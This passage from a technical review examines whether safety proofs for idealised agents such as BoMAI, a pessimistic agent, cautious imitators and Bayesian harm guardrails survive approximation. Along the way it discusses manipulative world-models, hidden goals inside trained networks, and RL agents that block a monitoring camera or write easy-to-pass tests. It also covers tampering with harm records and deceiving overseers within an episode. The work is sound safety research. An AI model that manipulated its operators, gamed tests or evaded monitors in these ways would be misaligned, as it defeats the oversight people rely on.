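The allowance also has to be small, even with a perfect model of the mentor. With ten bits, the agent can pick the best of about 1,000 things the mentor might have done, which could make it considerably better than the mentor. But a single bit can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to about 7%. The only events ruled out at every allowance are those with zero probability under the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best, and could not test the repair because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently.

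*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar rule to k generative models, without a mentor or a prior. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains.

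When s and R are both 1, each answer has the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in the 2021 imitator. In the office example, the method would then reply with probability 0.1, wait with probability 0.3 and abstain with probability 0.6. With five rounds, it would abstain 8% of the time instead of 60%, but the probability of a reply would rise to 0.23, more than twice what model C gives it.

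*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that this method becomes much less secure if an adversary controls the unsafe models. Its revised algorithm records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for the task. The analysis covers groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones. If Christiano's estimate is right, a group drawn at random from the universal prior would almost never meet that condition.

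## From uncomputable agents to systems that can be built

No algorithm can compute the exact weights of the universal prior or the resulting posterior, so any real system has to replace the ideal posterior with something computable. A theorem about the ideal agent applies to a real system only if the replacement has every property that the theorem's proof uses.

| What the proof uses | Designs that need it | Likely effect of approximation |
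|---|---|---|
| The truth in the model class | All three | The weight of the best honest model can fall without limit |
| Exact posterior weights | All three, the pessimist most of all | Very small weights disappear |
| Exact planning | BoMAI and the pessimist | Reward falls gradually, but the worst-case check can fail outright |
| An exact memory count | BoMAI | Spare memory can hold a dangerous world-model |
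| Rival models | The pessimist and the imitator | A single neural network has none |

### What approximation does to each proof

Cohen and colleagues say the first requirement makes BoMAI "extremely intractable". A smaller class would leave out the true world-model μ, and an honest model that is nearly right would have to take its place. The lifetime guarantees would then fail, because they rely on μ's weight probably never falling far below its starting value. Suppose a manipulative model predicts better than the honest one by an average of 0.001 bits per step. After a million steps, the honest model is 1,000 bits behind, so its weight relative to the manipulative model's has fallen by a factor of about 10^301, and it keeps falling. No fixed setting of α or β would keep the honest model in the set forever.

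The pessimist also depends on world-models with tiny weights. If μ has 1% of the posterior weight and its protective copy has 2^−50 of that, a thousand draws from the posterior have about a 1 in 10^14 chance of including the copy. A practical pessimist would therefore have to search for bad scenarios deliberately. Cohen and Hutter note that their safety theorem holds for any class that contains the altered copies of its own members. A neural network of fixed size may not meet this condition, because a network that needs all its capacity to predict the world has none left to recognize an event and switch to zero reward.

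Exact planning is infeasible even for short messages, since an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^148 messages of 100 characters. If a practical BoMAI searched only some of them, its performance guarantee would weaken gradually. In the earlier example, prediction errors of at most 1 meant that BoMAI could fall short of its mentor by at most 2. If its search also missed the best plan by up to 3, the shortfall could be 5. Missing good plans does not make BoMAI dangerous, because a benign world-model offers no reward for outside events. The pessimistic agent's safety, however, depends on detecting when a plan has a worst-case value of 0, which it cannot do if its search overlooks the one bad scenario.

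The memory penalty excludes the stored-reward model only if the agent is short of memory. Suppose again that simulating the room takes 1,000 cells and simulating the outside world takes another 200. Engineers can easily limit how much a network stores during an episode, but training rarely finds the most compact solution. If training succeeds only with 1,500 cells, the limit leaves enough room for the stored-reward model.

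### Minimax before AlphaZero

Cohen defends intractable designs by comparing them to minimax, which researchers understood before anyone could build AlphaZero. The minimax rule is to choose the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent always gives the best reply. It solves chess and Go in principle, but no computer can search either game to the end. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searches only promising lines of play, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Minimax gave its designers an ideal to approximate. Cohen and Hutter similarly hope that the pessimist will benefit when better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning arrive.

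In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen expected tree search, or something better, to replace BoMAI's exact planning. But Cohen acknowledged that an approximation might break the safety result, most plausibly by creating a "new attack surface for optimization daemons". These are unintended goal-directed processes that arise inside a learning system. Cohen was content to leave this problem for later research.

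An exact planner lists every sequence of actions and picks the best, so it can't contain a reasoner. But if a trained network chooses which plans to consider, a reasoner inside the network could leave out plans it dislikes. This would have the same effect as Shah's world-model that hides the better options, and it could happen even if BoMAI's own world-model were benign.

The analogy also works better for performance than for safety. A weak approximation of minimax loses games, so its designers notice and improve it, but a manipulative approximation of BoMAI may do well in every test because a patient manipulator would choose exactly the behavior that scores well.

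In the same discussion, Christiano asked whether hidden goals would be much easier to avoid in trained predictive models than in trained policies. Christiano would have bet against this at even odds but not at two to one, which implies a probability between a third and a half that it is true. Cohen expected hidden goals to be about equally likely in both cases, since learning to imitate a policy is also prediction.

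### One network has no rival

Christiano raised a more basic difficulty in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Training a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable model, and efficient algorithms will probably run only one model most of the time. The pessimistic and imitation agents need a second model that disagrees with the first. If ordinary training produces a manipulative network, no other network is running whose disagreement would trigger a request for help. Running enough models to be safe could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by the ratio of the prior weight on manipulative models to the prior weight on the true model, which Christiano thought could be 2^100 or more.

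BoMAI also plans with one model, which seems closer to current practice, but its theorem applies to the model with the highest posterior weight, whereas training stops at some network that predicts well. If the true world-model and the stored-reward model fit the data equally well, the theorem can't be used to predict which one training will find.

Kosoy suggested several ways to get rival models. Engineers could train a population of networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training. They could also train a second network to give the opposite answer to a particular question, then compare the two networks' training times or the sizes of their weights. If the opposite answer were almost as easy to fit, the system would have a reason to ask for help.

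Evan Hubinger doubted that gradient descent, the usual training method, could supply anything like the leading models of a Bayesian posterior. Networks trained in the same way tend to be highly correlated, and there is evidence that they differ less as they get larger. Suppose each of ten networks has a 10% chance of being manipulative. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are manipulative is 1 in 10 billion. If half of the risk comes from a training flaw that affects every network, the probability is at least 5%. Kosoy's second suggestion avoids some of this problem because it deliberately searches for disagreement instead of relying on chance to produce it.

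Cohen agreed that neural networks are a harder setting because they have no error bounds, and suggested that Gated Linear Networks, which have them, might be a safer building block. Hubinger thought most of the existential risk comes from neural networks' lack of worst-case guarantees. On that view, the imitator's theorem solves the problem for a kind of learner that developers are unlikely to use, because they would prefer a more efficient method even if they had far more computing power.

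### Short-sighted training and far-sighted behavior

BoMAI ignores later episodes by definition, whereas a network's goals depend on how people train and select it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a short-sighted objective does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as if it were playing a prisoner's dilemma against its future self. Defecting raises the current reward but lowers the next one by more. The objective gives no weight to the next reward, so a short-sighted agent should always defect.

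The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the lowest-reward learners with copies of more successful ones. Cooperators collect more reward over many steps, so the outer loop can favor them even though each learner's objective stays the same. Some agents that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also cooperated without any outer loop. Both problems went away when the researchers kept moving the learners between environments, so that no learner experienced the effects of its own actions.

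BoMAI's owners could create the same problem by running several versions and keeping whichever earned the most reward over a hundred episodes. A version that happened to make its operators more generous in later episodes would have an advantage. The causal diagram shows that BoMAI has no incentive to plan this, but it does not cover selection by the owners.

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, gives more encouraging evidence. Their method rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Training never passes the actual rewards from later steps back to earlier ones, so the agent does not learn multi-step schemes that the overseer would not approve of. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to write tests that are easy to pass, and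 MONA avoids this. In another, an agent in a small grid world is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera and push in more boxes, but the MONA agent does not.

These results support the causal argument for BoMAI's short horizon and suggest that the argument can apply to trained networks. They do not support the Eventual Benignity Theorem, because the experiments have no memory penalty and do not involve a choice between world-models. MONA cannot prevent an agent from deceiving the overseer in a single step, just as BoMAI may still manipulate its operator within an episode.

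### Bounding harm with a set of theories

Even if one network chooses the actions, a set of models could check them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. They compare the set of models to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but a committee that always uses the highest risk any member predicts never underestimates the danger.

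Their first result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of the harm and uses the theory with the largest product. After enough data, this theory's estimate is never below the true risk, but the result does not establish how much data is enough. If the class of theories does not include the true one, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the data best, and those could still be wrong about harm.

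For data that may change over time, the guardrail chooses its set of theories by the 2021 imitator's rule. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk estimate from any theory in the set is never below the true risk. This extends the imitator's theorem that the true model probably stays in the set to predictions of harm.

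Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not need such a set, but it is often useless. The bound is the largest product of any theory's weight and its estimated harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. If δ and that prior weight are both 0.01, a theory with half of the weight and an estimated harm of 1 in 1,000 makes the bound at least 5, although no probability can exceed 1.

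The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is one theory. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each.

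With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths with C at 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk of death each kill the agent 93% of the time.

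If all 1,024 theories start with equal weight, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 10^−5, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 10^−3. At large values of α, the guardrail still overestimated risk much more often than the theorem requires. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%, so most of its overestimates were for safer actions.

The experiment used exact posterior weights and a class of theories that included the true one, so it does not test whether the theorem still holds under approximation. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator, how to find a cautious theory efficiently, and how to limit excessive caution.

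The guardrail has a version of the stored-reward problem. One theory predicts harm, and another predicts what the records will show about harm, so they agree as long as nobody tampers with the records. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set, so if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

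*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) returns to a single network, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The network should approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Before training, another system rewrites most texts so that "X" becomes "this source claimed X". The developers can then ask the network whether X is true, not just what a person would say about it. The paper gives requirements but not a complete algorithm.

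The training rules also exclude the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor based on what happens after people use it. They may not even keep the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, because a predictor can make a forecast come true by influencing events. Developers can add observations made after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

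The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R_shell is 10^−12 and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion, but if C_bad is 10^12, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

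Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated false assurances of safety. They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal about consequences that would favor dangerous predictors.

The argument about R_shell is less convincing if networks favor simple patterns. If a million yes-or-no answers were independent coin flips, any particular pattern would have a probability of 2^−1,000,000. But a 100-bit rule could generate the whole pattern, and a prior that favors simplicity would give that pattern a probability of around 2^−100. The argument therefore depends on how common such rules are compared with honest predictors that have a similar loss. This is close to the ratio that Cohen and Christiano could not agree on, and the theorem does not settle it.

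The theorem also measures harm by the posterior that the network is supposed to approximate, not by the truth. If manipulative reasoners dominated that posterior, a perfect approximation would reproduce their predictions. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail and that nobody has biased the prior or the data. Their 2026 theorem deals with errors in the inference, whereas Cohen's earlier theorems assume exact inference and are meant to limit manipulators in the posterior.

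### Newer agents that defer to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent seems easier to approximate than the original pessimist because it does not need a set of rival models. It plans with the mixture, so one network could in principle make all its predictions. Ebtekar and Cohen cite evidence that neural networks work well because they approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction, and they hope existing training methods could be adapted to their agent. Only experiments can show whether the agent can be safe and useful enough for real tasks.

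The network would have to estimate extremely small probabilities. If the possible penalty, −L, is −10^15, a chance of permanent disaster of about 2 in 10^15 should be enough to make the agent defer. But the real environment never produces the penalty, so the training data contain no examples to check such an estimate against. Suwandi's counterexample showed that even correct decisions about deferral may not be enough.

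Plaut and colleagues avoid the universal prior, since their agent only has to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help in them. *Learning When Not to Learn* also does without the mentor, but its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which situations differ. If the agent has to divide each dimension into tenths, one dimension needs 10 cells and ten dimensions need 10 billion. Both methods have their own theorems and support the general idea of caution in unfamiliar situations, but they do not show that approximations of Cohen's agents are safe.

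### Agents inside the world they model

All of Cohen's proofs also assume that the agent keeps running the same algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

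On a real computer, someone could edit the pessimist's code. The precedent theorem would then no longer apply, because it covers only histories in which the original algorithm decides when to act. The theorem could cover an action by the agent that leads to the edit, but only if a fast enough program can recognize that action. BoMAI's verified operating system protects against some software errors, but not against a badly built room or a mistake like the misconfiguration that connected Claude models to the internet in 2026.

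The true world-model can also fall outside the agent's model class because the agent is part of the world. BoMAI partly avoids this because its world-models take the agent's actions as input and don't have to compute how the agent chose them. The true world-model can therefore be computable even though BoMAI is not. This works only if the computer affects the room only through the text it prints. If the operator can hear the fan speed up during a difficult calculation, the true world-model has to predict the calculation too.

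Other agents cause the same difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the first one's class. The plan to have many copies of BoMAI share one mentor could have this problem, since each copy's answers could influence the people the other copies have to predict. Limiting the class to fast programs would not help. If an agent evaluates every world-model that runs within a million steps, the agent itself needs more than a million steps, so a program that simulates it step by step is too slow to be in the class.

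Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. They call this version joint AIXI. It can fail in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct rewards goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because a program that copies the action keeps its prior weight whatever the agent does.

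The universal distribution leaves some probability for the sequence ending. If one rescales the predictions to always add up to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment, but whether it also learns random ones is an open question. The failure may never occur in practice, since it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

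Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A class of programs with access to this oracle can include models of worlds that contain agents like the one doing the modeling. An algorithm can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but researchers have not shown as much for AIXI. The resulting agent still needs unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would respond to a chance to improve itself.

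The pessimist's safety proof might hold in this setting, because a program with the oracle can still test for an event and then switch to zero reward. BoMAI's proof would need a new way to count memory, since a program could query the oracle again instead of storing information.
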